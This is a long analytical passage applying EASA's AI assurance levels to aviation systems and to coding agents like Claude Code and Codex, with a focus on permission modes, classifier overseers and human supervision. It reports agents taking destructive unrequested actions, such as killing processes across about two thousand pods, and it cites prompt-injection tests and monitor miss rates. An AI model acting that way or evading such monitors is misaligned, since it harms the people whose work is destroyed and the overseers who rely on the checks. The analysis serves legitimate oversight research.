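EASA also doesn't let applicants avoid the limit by combining two items developed to a lower level. Aviation practice normally lets engineers build a function whose failure would be Hazardous from two independent items developed to DAL C, instead of one developed to DAL B. EASA allows no such reduction for items inside an AI/ML constituent, so an applicant can't train two networks for a Hazardous function and present each as a DAL C item. Two networks trained on similar images might well fail on the same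 unusual runway, which would make their independence hard to prove, although EASA doesn't give this as its reason.

### One runway finder at 1B and at 2A

Suppose an applicant builds two products around a runway-finding network like Daedalean's, both at DAL C. The Level 1B product advises the pilot to go around when the approach looks wrong. The Level 2A product feeds an autopilot that flies the approach while the pilot monitors it and can disconnect it at any time.

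EASA requires nearly the same evidence about the network for both products. Both need images that represent the declared conditions (DM-01), a check that the ODD and the data sets are appropriate (DM-08), generalisation bounds (LM-04) and robustness tests (LM-13). Both also need to monitor their inputs (EXP-05), so that they flag a snow-covered runway if the applicant trained the network only on bare ones.

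The 1B product has to explain its advice. EXP-10 to EXP-12 cover the pilot's need to see quickly whether it recommends a go-around because the aircraft is too high or because the camera has lost the runway. The 2A product has to explain what the aircraft is doing, and it would also have to meet the objectives that assume the system acts. The applicant would have to show that the product keeps a picture of the situation (HF-01), strengthens the pilot's own awareness (HF-02) and requests a cross-check where procedures require one (HF-04), perhaps before continuing below a set height.

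In EASA's grid, moving from 1B to 2A adds a modest amount of human factors work, but the added authority could also raise the system's criticality. A pilot who gets bad advice in clear daylight can look out of the window and ignore it. If the autopilot follows a false runway position close to the ground, the pilot may have only seconds to notice and take over. The safety assessment might then rate the failure Hazardous instead of Major, which would put the network at DAL B, where EASA won't accept it. A monitor that compared the network with another source of position would make the aircraft safer, but the applicant couldn't use it to bring the network back to DAL C.

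### Scaling in the 2025 and 2026 drafts

Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation* reports that NPA 2025-07 addresses Levels 1 and 2 and data-driven AI. The proposal keeps both axes from Issue 02. EASA told Halldale that the framework would initially limit the criticality of AI systems, but didn't give the cut-off. The proposal bars online learning, in which a system keeps changing its model during operation, so an organisation would have to retrain offline and introduce the new version through a documented change process.

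The European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots, objects to part of this approach. It told Halldale that human operators must remain the sole decision-makers, and it warned against rules that regulators or companies could interpret as giving AI even limited operational authority in safety-critical contexts. On that view, extra human factors evidence can't make up for the authority a Level 2 system holds. The dispute may not affect many products for years. Andrew Mitchell, head of training at the flight school FTE Jerez, told Halldale that EASA expects no Level 2 or 3A approvals before 2035. If he is right, most applicants until then will be working at Level 1, where differences in criticality will matter more than differences in authority.

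Proposed Issue 03, the June 2026 draft, extends the scale in the other direction. EASA predicted in Issue 02 that work on Level 3 would probably add objectives. The unofficial summary *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* suggests that the draft also changes the purpose of safety risk mitigation, from covering gaps in the other evidence to addressing the dangers of advanced automation that runs with little or no direct human oversight. That would tie safety risk mitigation, the smallest block, more closely to AI level.

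The same summary describes a "net safety benefit" provision that would lower the demands on some systems. Certification has traditionally been based on what happens when a system fails, with no credit for the accidents it might prevent. Under the provision, an applicant who shows that an AI system makes operations safer overall could have the system's required assurance level reduced by one. *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* reports that the reduction would not apply to the most catastrophic failure conditions or take the level below a set floor, and that a dedicated EASA governance board would judge each case. This blog post is the only source for these details, and EASA's announcement of the draft doesn't mention the provision, so its exact terms are uncertain.

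If the report is accurate, this would be a change from Issue 02, which allows no reduction for items inside an AI/ML constituent. In the Issue 02 grid, a reduction from DAL C to DAL D appears to make about two dozen assurance objectives optional. If the final Issue 03 keeps the same limit, EASA would accept an item at DAL C that it would refuse at DAL B.

The argument for the provision is strongest where the alternative is no protection at all. Suppose a small aircraft has no system to warn of other traffic, and a camera-based one would catch most conflicts. Demanding the strictest assurance could keep that system off the aircraft and leave the pilot worse off. But the applicant has to prove the benefit, and much of the proof comes from evidence about data, generalisation and robustness, which a lower assurance level would require less of. Operational experience could supply some of the missing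 evidence. According to the summary, EASA allows for "shadow operations", in which a system runs to gather real-world data. A traffic detector's output could be compared with what pilots saw and radar detected on thousands of flights before anyone relied on it.

In its September 2026 paper for Asia-Pacific authorities, EASA accepts that some AI applications bring a demonstrable safety benefit, but insists that introducing AI "cannot lower safety expectations". These statements are compatible if the expectations apply to the safety of the whole operation, but they conflict if the expectations apply to how rigorously engineers develop each item.

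### Reliance on a tool's output

In the September paper, EASA also says that assurance effort should match both the safety risk and "the degree of reliance placed on the AI-based system", which the Issue 02 grid doesn't use as an axis. This principle is why tools are exempt from qualification when someone verifies their output fully and independently.

Established standards for airborne software already require a company to qualify a tool when it uses the tool to skip or automate a required check and nobody verifies the result. EASA carried this idea into Issue 02 as objective LM-03. The applicant documents the "credit sought" from the training environment, meaning the work it wants the environment to replace, and qualifies the environment accordingly.

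One use case in Issue 02 is software that looks for damage in X-ray images. Suppose a maintenance company uses such software to mark possible cracks in a wing part. If an inspector examines every image before seeing the marks, she can still find a crack that the software misses, so the company relies on the software very little. If she opens only the images that the software flagged, the company relies on it completely for all the others. The AI level is the same in both cases, because the software analyses information for a person who decides, and a missed crack is equally dangerous. Yet the second arrangement needs much stronger evidence that the software works.

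In a third arrangement, which is harder to judge, the inspector looks at every image, but with the marks already on the screen. Her check may not be independent, because the marks draw her eye to some places and away from others. EASA warns in the same paper that people may over-trust a system's output and that placing a human "in the loop" is not enough. An authority applying the principle would have to look at how the inspectors work, including how long they spend on images without marks.

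Full verification can also take as long as doing the job by hand. An inspector who studies every X-ray image from scratch gets a second opinion from the software but saves no time. The exemption is more useful where checking an answer is much easier than finding it. For example, software may compare thousands of combinations to find a maintenance schedule. A planner with a separate, simple program can then confirm in minutes that the schedule meets every deadline. In that case, a company could use a tool it can't explain, as long as the checking program is sound and covers everything that matters for safety.

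## Where tool-using agents fall on the scale

Applying the steps in Issue 02 to five deployments, ranging from a chat window to a group of agents in a laboratory, shows how well EASA's rules handle general-purpose systems. Each deployment is easiest to classify if its settings stay fixed, but users of real products can change them.

### Permission modes in current products

Claude Code, a coding agent from the AI company Anthropic, has six modes that differ in how much it may do without asking. The table summarizes Anthropic's *Permission modes* and leaves out some exceptions.

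| Mode | What runs without asking | What happens to other actions |
|---|---|---|
| Manual | Mostly reading files and running read-only commands | The user approves or refuses each one |
| Accept edits | Also edits and common file commands, including deletion, in the working folder | The user approves or refuses each one |
| Plan | Reading and exploratory commands | Edits wait until the user approves a written plan |
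| Auto | Reading, and edits in the working folder | A second AI model, the classifier, allows or blocks them |
| Don't ask | Reading, and whatever the user approved in advance | Claude Code refuses them |
| Bypass permissions | Nearly everything | A few dangerous actions still bring a prompt or a refusal |

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) announced that individual and team subscribers would start in auto mode by default from 14 August. Later versions start interactive terminal sessions in auto mode on every plan.

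OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, has a sandbox mode, which limits what it can technically do, and a separate approval policy, which sets when it must ask for approval. Under the strictest of the common policies, Codex asks before running any command outside a trusted set. Under another, it works freely inside the sandbox and asks before going beyond it, and under a third it never asks. The user normally answers these requests but can pass eligible ones to a reviewer agent.

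### A chat assistant that answers questions

Suppose the online shop's developer pastes her payment code into a chat assistant and asks why some customers pay twice. The assistant has no tools and produces only text. She is the end user, and the high-level task is to find the cause and choose a fix. The assistant analyses the code and may recommend one fix over another, which is support to decision-making. She keeps full authority because nothing changes until she edits the code herself.

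That makes the assistant Level 1B. It would still be 1B for a user who only asks for summaries, because the level depends on everything the system can do. A company that wanted 1A would need an assistant that could not recommend anything, which is hard to build from a general-purpose model.

Giving the assistant web search doesn't change its level. It would choose which pages to open without asking, but EASA tells applicants not to classify small internal functions like this separately. The level also stays the same if the developer pastes in a corrected file without reading it, because she had the means to check it.

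### A coding agent that asks before each command

In Claude Code's Manual mode, the developer is still the end user, and the high-level task is to repair the checkout. The agent reads the code on its own, proposes a command, and runs it if the developer approves.

As with the radio-frequency assistant, a person decides and the software carries out the decision, so EASA's text could support either 1B or 2A. One approved command can start a script that changes hundreds of files, which looks more like a course of action than like sending one number to a radio. Because some doubt remains, the agent is 2A under the rule that doubtful cases get the higher level.

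An agent that shows a developer each command before running it sits at the lower edge of level 2A. By contrast, a pilot using an automatic landing system can reverse the system's decision to continue the landing after the system has made it.

### Automatic approval while the developer watches

In auto mode, the developer reads the log as the agent works, and a classifier allows or blocks each command that the agent can't run without approval. The classifier is part of the product, so its approval does not preserve the developer's authority. In EASA's terms, the agent and classifier together make decisions without needing approval from the other member of the team, the developer.

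The user can still intervene by typing a new instruction, taking over a file, or changing mode while the agent runs. If the user switches to Manual while the classifier is checking an action, Anthropic discards any verdict that would not have been requested in Manual mode, and Claude Code prompts the user instead.

At 2A, the user must be able to cross-check every decision. A command can start and finish before she has read it, so she has partial authority at best, which is characteristic of 2B. The agent's ability to exchange information in ordinary language and change the plan as the work goes on also fits 2B. The fit is imperfect because auto mode prompts the agent to keep working without stopping for clarifying questions, while EASA considers communication essential to collaboration.

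Level 2B also requires that the user can intervene in every decision or action. When an action takes effect immediately, she can intervene only by undoing it. Auto mode blocks many actions that can't be undone, including destroying files that existed before the session, sending sensitive data to outside addresses, and mass deletion in cloud storage. She can reverse most of the remaining actions, such as edits to code with a recorded history. The argument for 2B depends on those blocks. In bypass mode, the agent could destroy data while she watched, and she would lose the control that Level 2 requires. Level 3A would then be the better classification, even though she was present throughout.

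### An agent left to run for hours

Now the developer gives the agent the task on Friday evening, with access to the shop's network, and goes home. Companies already work this way. Anthropic reports that Nuro, which develops self-driving vehicles, has agents try to raise its evaluation scores overnight and return finished work by morning.

The developer is the end user, if anyone is. The high-level task is still to repair the checkout, but the agent now does all the sensing, analysing, deciding and acting. In September 2026, EASA described Level 3 as operation with "limited or no real-time human end-user intervention", which fits an overnight run well. The developer can't intervene in every action while asleep, and the applicant would have to describe her role in the concept of operations as leaving the agent to run and coming back later. She could still be said to keep Level 2 authority,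 because EASA's definitions depend on what the end user is able to do and she can read the log. EASA's own example weighs against that, since it places a drone fleet at 3A even though the operator supervising it could presumably look at any drone at any moment.

Whether a deployment is 3A or 3B depends on whether an alert reaches the user. In an interactive session, Claude Code shows a notification when the classifier blocks an action. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in total, auto mode pauses and permission prompts return. If those messages reach the user's phone and the user can respond, the deployment is 3A.

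It is a weak form of 3A, however, because Claude Code notifies the user only when the classifier flags an action. If the classifier wrongly allows an action, the user gets no alert.

Another program can also start Claude Code non-interactively, with nobody at the keyboard, so there is normally no prompt to fall back on. When the number of blocks reaches the limit, the blocked action doesn't run, the agent keeps working and nobody is notified. Unless the company has built its own alert, that run is Level 3B.

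The June 2026 draft may be relevant here because it would let a separate system take the place of the remote person, which the unofficial summary of the draft calls "delegated oversight". The classifier in Claude Code and the reviewer in Codex resemble such a system, but they may not be independent enough. OpenAI's *Auto-review* describes the reviewer as a Codex agent with a narrower job than the main one. Anthropic's classifier usually runs on Claude Sonnet 5, whichever model does the work, and it does not see the contents of files and web pages that the agent reads, so hostile text there can't manipulate it directly. But each company supplies both the agent and its checker, and EASA would have to say how much separation is enough. Even an approved overseer would not bring the deployment down to Level 2, because no person would have regained authority.

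### Many agents in a laboratory

Suppose an AI laboratory uses a group of agents to speed up the code that trains its models. One agent divides up the work, others write code and launch test runs on a shared computing cluster, and another compares the results and assigns the next round of work.

The end user might be the researcher who wrote the instruction, the engineer on duty for the cluster, or the colleague who later uses the faster code. Only the engineer could override anything during the operation. If the laboratory gives her alerts and a way to stop the agents, her role is close to the drone operator's, and 3A is reasonable. If it hasn't given anybody that job, no end user takes part and the group is at 3B.

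In Anthropic's auto mode, checks between agents may well prevent harm, but they return no authority to a person because a model performs all of them. That model, a classifier, reviews a task before a sub-agent (an agent that another agent starts) begins it. It then reviews the sub-agent's actions under the same rules as its parent's, and finally its report. It also reviews messages that one agent sends to another.

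The levels in the table are this reference's own application of Issue 02. EASA has classified none of these deployments.

| Deployment | End user | High-level task | Functions allocated to the system | Authority the end user keeps | Level |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat assistant without tools | Person asking | Find a cause and choose a remedy | Analysis, support to decisions | Full | 1B |
| Agent that asks before each command | Developer | Repair the checkout | Analysis, proposals, execution after approval | Full | 2A; 1B is arguable |
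| Agent with automatic approval, developer watching | Developer | Repair the checkout | All four, under supervision | Partial | 2B; 3A if it can take irreversible actions |
| Agent left alone for hours | Developer, remotely | Repair the checkout | All four | Limited, upon alerting | 3A; 3B if no alert reaches anyone |
| Many agents in a laboratory | Engineer on duty, if the laboratory appoints one | Speed up the training code | All four, plus dividing the work | None, or limited upon alerting | 3B; 3A with an appointed engineer |

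### Changing mode in the middle of a task

The same copy of Claude Code can fit every row except the chat assistant's, and the user can change modes with a keystroke. When a prompt appears for a shell command, she can approve the command and switch to auto mode in the same answer. Switching back is just as easy.

Under EASA's rules, an AI level is static and reflects the highest capability the system offers, so Claude Code as shipped takes the level of its least supervised use. That is 3B, because anybody can start it non-interactively with the permission checks off. A developer who approves every command is still using a 3B product, just as Proxima is still a 2B co-pilot during a quiet cruise. Developers often turn the checks off. Anthropic reported in August 2026 that 25% of interactive sessions started in bypass mode.

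The result is strict and rather uninformative, since any agent with a similar range of modes would get the same level. It also puts the product outside the scope of Issue 02.

A company could try to get a lower level by locking the settings. Administrators can remove auto mode from Claude Code for a whole organisation. *Running Codex safely* gives a configuration for OpenAI's own use that restricts Codex to a read-only sandbox or one that limits where it can write, so staff can't choose full access.

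A version without the higher modes could have a lower level, but Issue 02 does not specify whether a lock counts as removal when the capability is still in the software. In aviation, DO-178C already lets a manufacturer leave code on board that is meant to run only in certain configurations, provided there is evidence that it can't start by accident. By analogy, a company would have to show that neither the user nor the agent could undo the lock, which is harder when the agent is designed to change files and run commands.

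### Allocation schemes without a fixed boundary

At Level 2, EASA requires the set of tasks in the allocation scheme to stay fixed. A coding agent, however, has a shell, which lets it run almost any command the computer accepts. If no existing tool can trace a double charge, the agent can write one and use it. It can also start sub-agents, and Anthropic warns developers that these inherit the parent's permission mode when that mode is accept-edits, auto or bypass.

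A list of what the agent can access might define its scheme, but a list of tasks can't. EASA's altitude example gives this reading some support, because it defines the scheme by the controls the system has access to, such as the flaps and the thrust setting. For a coding agent, the equivalent would be the folders it may change, the servers it may contact and the passwords it holds. A new script would then use the same access in a new way, and the scheme would stay fixed.

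The comparison holds only as far as the effects of that access are known. Engineers have measured how flaps change an aircraft's flight. Access to the shop's payment server allows refunds, deletions, price changes and whatever else the server's software permits, including combinations nobody has tried. So an assessor could accept the reading for an agent confined to a copy of the code, but would have much less reason to accept it for one with the payment password.

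Even a boundary defined by access may move during a run. OpenAI's Codex can request to run an action outside its sandbox, and with Auto-review, a separate agent evaluates the request. Claude Code's sandboxed commands have no network access by default, but the agent can list the servers a command needs, and if the classifier approves, that command alone can reach them. In both cases, one model requests wider access and another can grant it, so designers no longer fix the boundary before the operation.

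Anthropic does prevent some kinds of expansion. By default, auto mode blocks the agent from launching another agent loop that runs without human approval or a sandbox. It also blocks the agent from sending keystrokes to its own terminal window to operate its own controls, which the classifier treats as an attempt to change its permissions or oversight. However, these blocks depend on a model's judgement, as does enforcement of the limits a user states in conversation. If a user types "don't push", the classifier blocks matching actions, but the limit can disappear when the software condenses a long conversation to save space. For a hard guarantee, Anthropic recommends a deny rule, which applies in every mode and is the closest thing in the product to a fixed limit.

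EASA's text rules out Level 2 for an agent with a truly open scheme, but it does not specify which level applies instead. The classification table sorts systems by authority, and a developer could keep full authority over such an agent by approving every step. The instruction to choose the higher level in case of doubt would put that agent at 3A, which describes the developer's position badly.

Evidence is also a problem because Objective CO-06 calls for a functional breakdown to the lowest level, which can't include tools the agent writes during a run. Issue 02 covers only models that stay frozen after approval. An agent's scripts and saved notes can change what it does next even while its model stays frozen, and EASA doesn't say whether that is acceptable.

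### Runs with no end user

Software teams often start agents automatically, such as when someone submits new code. Claude Code's "don't ask" mode suits this use because the session never waits for input. Nobody works with the agent while it runs, and the person who wrote its configuration may have left the company.

A system with no end user could belong at either end of the scale. An agent that only counts failed tests for an archive might fit the new Level 0, which EASA reserves for systems with no link to decision-making. An agent that repairs the failures decides and acts, so it is at Level 3B.

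EASA's levels are less clear about a person who reviews an agent's work after it finishes. Agents often deliver their work as a pull request, a proposed change that joins the main code only when somebody accepts it. The reviewer doesn't control the agent's steps but decides whether the result takes effect. EASA currently separates 3A from 3B by the presence of an end user "in the loop of operations". The reviewer is in that loop only if the operation continues until the change goes live, rather than ending when the agent stops.

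### One instruction, thousands of actions

Every version of the coding agent has the same high-level task, "repair the checkout", whether the run takes four commands or four thousand. Under the rule against slicing, the individual commands count as part of that task, just as image cropping counts as part of finding the runway in Daedalean's system.

But an agent's intermediate steps, unlike the landing system's cropping of an image, can change things outside the system. Anthropic describes a long internal session in which Claude tried to kill processes across about two thousand pods, the units that run software on a computing cluster. It also queued deletions that would have torn down training jobs using hundreds of processors. The classifier flagged the commands before they ran. An assessor who had classified the session only by its assigned task would have had no reason to look for such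 a monitoring function.

EASA's rule is meant to leave out functions that "the end user is not supposed to oversee or supervise". A pilot isn't supposed to oversee the cropping of images. But the makers of coding agents think somebody should oversee the deletion of other people's work, since they built prompts and classifiers for such actions. Commands with such effects could therefore count as functions in their own right without breaking the rule. This is an inference, because EASA has given no test for deciding which internal steps a person should oversee.

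One workable test would be whether a step has any effect outside the system before a person accepts the result. Suppose an agent works all weekend in a sealed container with a copy of the code and no live passwords, and its only output is a pull request. Its commands then affect only the container. On Monday the developer decides whether to accept the suggested change, so the agent has supported a decision, and the deployment could be 1B despite two days without supervision. OpenAI's Codex partly matches this arrangement, since its cloud tasks run in isolated containers that prevent access to the user's own computer and unrelated data.

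The developer could instead run the agent in auto mode on her own machine that weekend. By default, Anthropic lets the agent push changes to any branch of the repository it is working in, including the main one, although the classifier blocks it from merging a pull request that no person has approved. If the shop publishes its main branch automatically, a pushed edit could reach customers on Saturday. The agent would then have acted on the shop before she saw its work, which would put the deployment at Level 3.

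## Whether a person can keep authority over a long-running agent

EASA's AI levels depend on what the end user can do, which is to intervene in every action at Level 2 or override the system upon an alert at Level 3A. Both abilities have conditions, and a long agent run makes most of them harder to meet. For example, a developer may find on Monday that an agent's weekend edit has already reached customers. She can then read the log, undo the edit and overrule the agent, but she could do none of that on Saturday because she didn't know about the edit.

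To intervene, a person has to notice a problem, understand it well enough to choose a response, and carry out that response through a working control before the effect is complete. A pilot monitoring Boeing's auto-taxi system can do this if she has a clear view, a few seconds and brakes. At Level 3A, EASA expects no permanent oversight from the end user, so the user needs an alert to notice a problem.

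### Time to react

A pilot can watch a bad turn develop while an aircraft taxis slowly, but many of a coding agent's commands finish before the developer can read them. With permission prompts, she can take as long as she likes to decide. Without them, she can only undo the result, and the time she has for that depends on what the agent touches. A bad edit on a separate branch can wait days to be fixed, but a refund to a customer's card can't. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) used Claude to rate nearly a million tool calls, which are single uses of a tool such as running a command, and classified only 0.8% as irreversible. At that rate, an unattended run of a thousand calls would still include about eight irreversible ones.

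EASA tells applicants to inform the user before the system acts if the outcome affects the conduct of the operation. For example, a system that can lower the landing gear should tell the crew first, because the gear changes how the aircraft performs. An agent would similarly notify its user before any step that has an effect outside its workspace, then wait long enough for an answer. Overnight, that wait could last eight hours, which would defeat much of the purpose of running the agent while its user sleeps.

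In the same study, Anthropic measured how long Claude Code worked before it finished, asked a question or was interrupted by the user. The median was about 45 seconds. The 99.9th percentile, which only one turn in a thousand exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes in late September 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January 2026, then fell slightly. These figures cover only interactive sessions and predate the switch to auto mode as the default, so they probably understate how long agents work alone now. They also don't measure whether anyone was watching during the longest turns.

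METR, an organisation that measures what AI models can do, estimates a different quantity, the time horizon. This is the length of task a model can complete at a stated success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. Anthropic cites METR's figure of nearly five hours, at a 50% success rate, for Claude Opus 4.5. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (2026) put an early version of Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more in May, but METR warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable on its current tasks.

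A time horizon measures task length by how long a person would take, so a model may finish a five-hour task much sooner. A supervisor can use it to estimate how much work can arrive for review at once, though half of the tasks at the 50% horizon will have failed. Anthropic concludes that its models could handle more autonomy than users give them. If so, unattended runs could get longer without any new model.

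### Whether people notice a dangerous action

Even with unlimited time, a person has to recognise that a command is dangerous. Anthropic tested this with 1,053 paid professional testers, whom a research vendor recruited for a coding study. They used Claude Code in a test environment and knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it, though nothing dangerous ever ran. Anthropic compared the testers' answers with auto mode's verdicts on the same commands.

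| | Auto mode blocked the command | Auto mode allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused the command | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The testers caught 13.6% of the dangerous commands and auto mode caught 89%. The testers caught six of the 116 commands that auto mode's classifier missed, so adding their check would have raised the number caught from 937 to 943. If people and the classifier made their mistakes independently, the testers should have caught about 16.

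The testers also refused a smaller share of the dangerous commands as a session went on, from about 17% early to about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while auto mode's rate stayed flat.

Anthropic was testing its own product, in a study that supported a change it wanted to make. The testers may have been careless because they were not protecting their own code, or more careful because they knew they were being evaluated. Anthropic reports that in real use, people approve 97% of permission prompts. That figure alone proves little, because most prompts are for harmless commands, but it does show that reviewers rarely see anything worth refusing.

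Every tester had the authority that EASA's definitions require, because the command could not run until the tester answered the prompt, and a refusal would have stopped it. Their agent was nominally at Level 2A.

Lisanne Bainbridge argued in *Ironies of Automation* (1983) that even highly motivated people can't keep their attention on a source where very little happens for more than about half an hour. In *Performance Consequences of Automation-Induced "Complacency"* (1993), Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh had 40 people do steering and fuel tasks in a flight simulation while an automatic routine looked for malfunctions. When the routine's reliability stayed constant, participants became much worse at spotting its failures after about 20 minutes, though they did well when monitoring was their only task. Developers supervising an agent usually have other work to do, which is often why they started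 it.

### What developers do instead of approving

Developers can also reduce approval prompts without turning them all off. According to Anthropic, by June 2026 about half of Claude Code's active command-line users had written rules that allowed some shell commands to run without a prompt. Many of those rules covered interpreters such as Python, which can run almost any program.

More experienced users also rely more on automatic approval. Anthropic found that new users approved everything automatically in about 20% of sessions, while users with 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for users with around ten sessions. Anthropic's explanation is that they stop checking each step and instead monitor the overall work, intervening when something needs redirection. On this view, oversight is effective if the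 person can intervene when it matters.

That is plausible, but the reasons people gave for interrupting are mostly unrelated to safety. In Anthropic's sample, 32% of interruptions supplied missing technical context or corrections, and 17% happened because Claude was slow, hanging or excessive. The other common reasons were that the user had enough help already, wanted to do the next step personally or had changed the requirements. Some corrections might have prevented harm. Experienced users may also give the agent harder tasks, which would need more interruptions anyway. The data support the claim that these users steer the agent, but are weak evidence of whether they would catch a destructive command.

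Supervision also declines as tasks get more complex. Among customers who build their own agents on its models, Anthropic found some human involvement in 87% of tool calls on the simplest tasks and 67% on highly complex ones. Claude made these ratings and sometimes detected a human where there was none, so the true figures may be lower. Approving each step becomes impractical when a task has hundreds of steps.

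### Understanding a run after the fact

A developer judging a whole weekend of an agent's work needs to do more than recognise a bad command. EASA asks applicants to fit the detail of an explanation to the user's expertise and the situation, because a long explanation takes up attention and a short one may leave the user not understanding what happened. Cockpit designers can choose the level of detail in advance for each kind of event. That is harder for a coding agent, which may produce a log of several hundred commands about a fault nobody had seen before.

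The developer could read the agent's own summary instead. EASA also requires the applicant to ensure that explanations are valid (EXP-17). This is difficult here because a model can write a clear summary that omits the step that mattered. To check the summary against the log, she would still have to read the several hundred commands.

Training helps pilots more than it helps the user of a coding agent. EASA uses the term "latent explainability" for what users learn about a system before they operate it, which lets them interpret its behaviour without an explanation at the time. That knowledge stays accurate while the system stays the same, but a coding agent's maker can replace the model or change the default permissions from one week to the next.

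People seem to engage more with larger decisions. Anthropic reports that users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. This suggests that users read the plans, but it doesn't show that they would recognise a harmful one, because some rejections will be matters of taste. A few approvals of decisions big enough to think about may preserve more authority than a prompt for every command, provided the agent then keeps to the plan.

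Software is also a favourable case because, as Anthropic points out, people can test, compare and review code before releasing it. A reviewer may have a harder time where checking a result takes the same expertise as producing it, as in much of law or medicine.

### A stop that leaves things safe

A user at the keyboard can interrupt Claude Code at any time, but this may not end the operation. The agent may already have started a job on another machine, scheduled a task for midnight or sent a message that a colleague has acted on. If the agent has exceeded its permitted scope, the stop control may no longer work on it.

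Stopping an agent can itself cause damage. If the agent is moving the shop's customer records to a new database, stopping it halfway might leave some records in both places and others in neither. Pilots who disconnect auto-taxi, by contrast, still have a working aircraft that they can brake and steer. EASA's September paper lists training, responsibility, alerting, override and recovery as parts of a workable human role, and recovery may be the hardest to provide for agents. Designers would have to divide the work into steps that either finish or change nothing, and keep a record of everything the agent starts elsewhere.

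### Alerts at Level 3A

When EASA's drone operator gets an alert, she only has to end the flight. She doesn't need to know why the drone is in trouble. A developer woken at two in the morning by an alert about a blocked command would have to work out what the agent was doing, and why, before she could choose among several responses. Her job would be closer to the drone operator's if the only response were to freeze the run until morning, but that would require a run she can safely freeze at any point.

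She also depends on the alert going off, and Claude Code's classifier missed 11% of the dangerous commands in Anthropic's study. Anthropic hired Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, to insert synthetic attacks into records of real coding sessions. The classifier missed 12% of Apollo's attacks at first and 7% after Anthropic strengthened it. Anthropic cautions that these attacks were more malicious than anything Claude would do unprompted, so the rate doesn't carry over to ordinary use.

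Over a long run, the chance that the classifier misses at least one dangerous command grows with each one the agent issues, whatever the true miss rate is. If an agent issued ten dangerous commands over a month of overnight runs, and the classifier had an independent 11% chance of missing each, it would catch all ten only about 31% of the time. Ten may be far too many for a well-behaved agent.

Aviation systems can more easily warn their users because their designers declare the operating conditions in advance. EASA wants the user to learn of unsafe operating conditions in time to correct them (EXP-19), and a landing system can raise such a warning when the light is too poor for its camera. A general-purpose agent has few declared limits, so its monitor has to estimate the likely harm of each action instead, which is much harder.

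The agent can raise an alert itself by stopping to ask. Anthropic found that Claude Code asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest, and that 11% of its stops were to get approval or confirmation. These stops are useful, but they depend on the model recognising its own uncertainty, and Anthropic warns that Claude may not be stopping at the right moments.

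### EASA's remote and delegated oversight

EASA has been working on this problem for systems that nobody watches continuously. In August 2025 it held a panel on human oversight in Level 3 AI, with speakers from companies including Boeing, Rolls-Royce and Airbus (EASA, 2025).

According to *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm*, the June 2026 draft relies on two forms of oversight at Level 3. In *remote oversight*, a person responds to alerts. In *delegated oversight*, an independent "operational oversight system" emulates a watchful human. Neither form has reached rulemaking, because the November 2025 proposal stops at Level 2. Comments on that proposal closed in March, and Ryan reports that EASA had not yet responded to them in September.

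Remote oversight needs everything Level 3A needs, including a working alert and a safe response. Delegated oversight replaces the person with another system, and EASA would have to decide how good that system must be. It could require the system to match an ordinary reviewer, but the results from the 1,053 testers make that a very low standard, which Claude Code's classifier easily exceeds. It could instead require the system to match an attentive expert who understands the task, but nobody has measured the classifier against that standard. The remaining option is to set a target that doesn't refer to human performance.

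Some evidence from real use suggests that an automated overseer reduces harm. Anthropic examined Claude Code sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety pipeline had flagged, using a model to grade the harm in each and how explicitly the user had asked for it. In 6.3% of the manually approved sessions, the agent had taken a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of the auto mode sessions. Users chose their own mode, so the groups may have differed in other ways, such as the riskiness of their work.

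How much an overseer adds also depends on the underlying model. In tests commissioned by Anthropic, Trajectory Labs ran 72 scenarios ten times each, with malicious instructions hidden in content the agent read. No attack succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode. But only 0.09% succeeded against the latest Claude models with the permission checks off, so the models themselves accounted for most of the resistance. The overseer made a larger difference with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, where attacks succeeded 19.03% of the time with full access and 5.83% under Auto-review.

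Some monitors also read the reasoning that a model writes out before it acts, which can reveal what an agent is about to do and give the overseer time to react. OpenAI reported in September 2026 that the reasoning of GPT-6 Astra, its flagship model, was harder to monitor. An overseer that relies on this reasoning could become less effective when the company replaces the underlying model, even if the overseer stays the same. EASA's practice of approving a frozen system would help, since an approval could cover a particular agent together with its overseer and lapse when either changed.

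### Human oversight under Article 14

Article 14 of the AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. As far as is appropriate, the overseers must be able to understand the system's capacities and limits, detect anomalies, resist the tendency to over-rely on its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system in a safe state.

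These demands are close to the conditions for Level 2 authority, and they explicitly include a safe halt, which EASA's definitions of the levels leave out. Article 26 of the Act also requires the organisation using the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

Article 14 applies to aviation products through EASA's own rules. EASA wrote the November 2025 proposal in response to the section of the Act that contains Article 14. The shop's coding agent would normally fall outside Article 14 because repairing a checkout page is not one of the Act's high-risk uses.

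*When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* reports that EASA intends both remote and delegated oversight to satisfy Article 14. Remote oversight fits fairly easily, as long as the person can understand the alert and stop the system. Delegated oversight is harder to reconcile with the article, which calls for oversight by "natural persons". The article does let oversight measures vary with the system's risks, autonomy and context of use, and a person could still set the machine overseer's limits, review its records and withdraw the system from service. But the article covers the period of use, so very little of its requirement would be met if a machine did all the overseeing during an operation and people only read the records a week later.

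### Classifying by stated design or by actual supervision

A company could describe its agent as Level 2B because the developer can intervene at any time, even though hardly any developer does so effectively. EASA's rules base the level on the applicant's concept of operations, which favours the stated design over what developers do in practice.

There are good practical reasons for that. The applicant needs the level during development, before there is any operation to observe, and can't test a product against the habits of every future customer. If actual supervision decided the level, the same agent might be at 2A in the morning and 3A after its user's fiftieth prompt, which a static level could not represent. Aviation also has other ways to deal with poor supervision, including pilot licences, limits on duty time, and airline training and performance checks.

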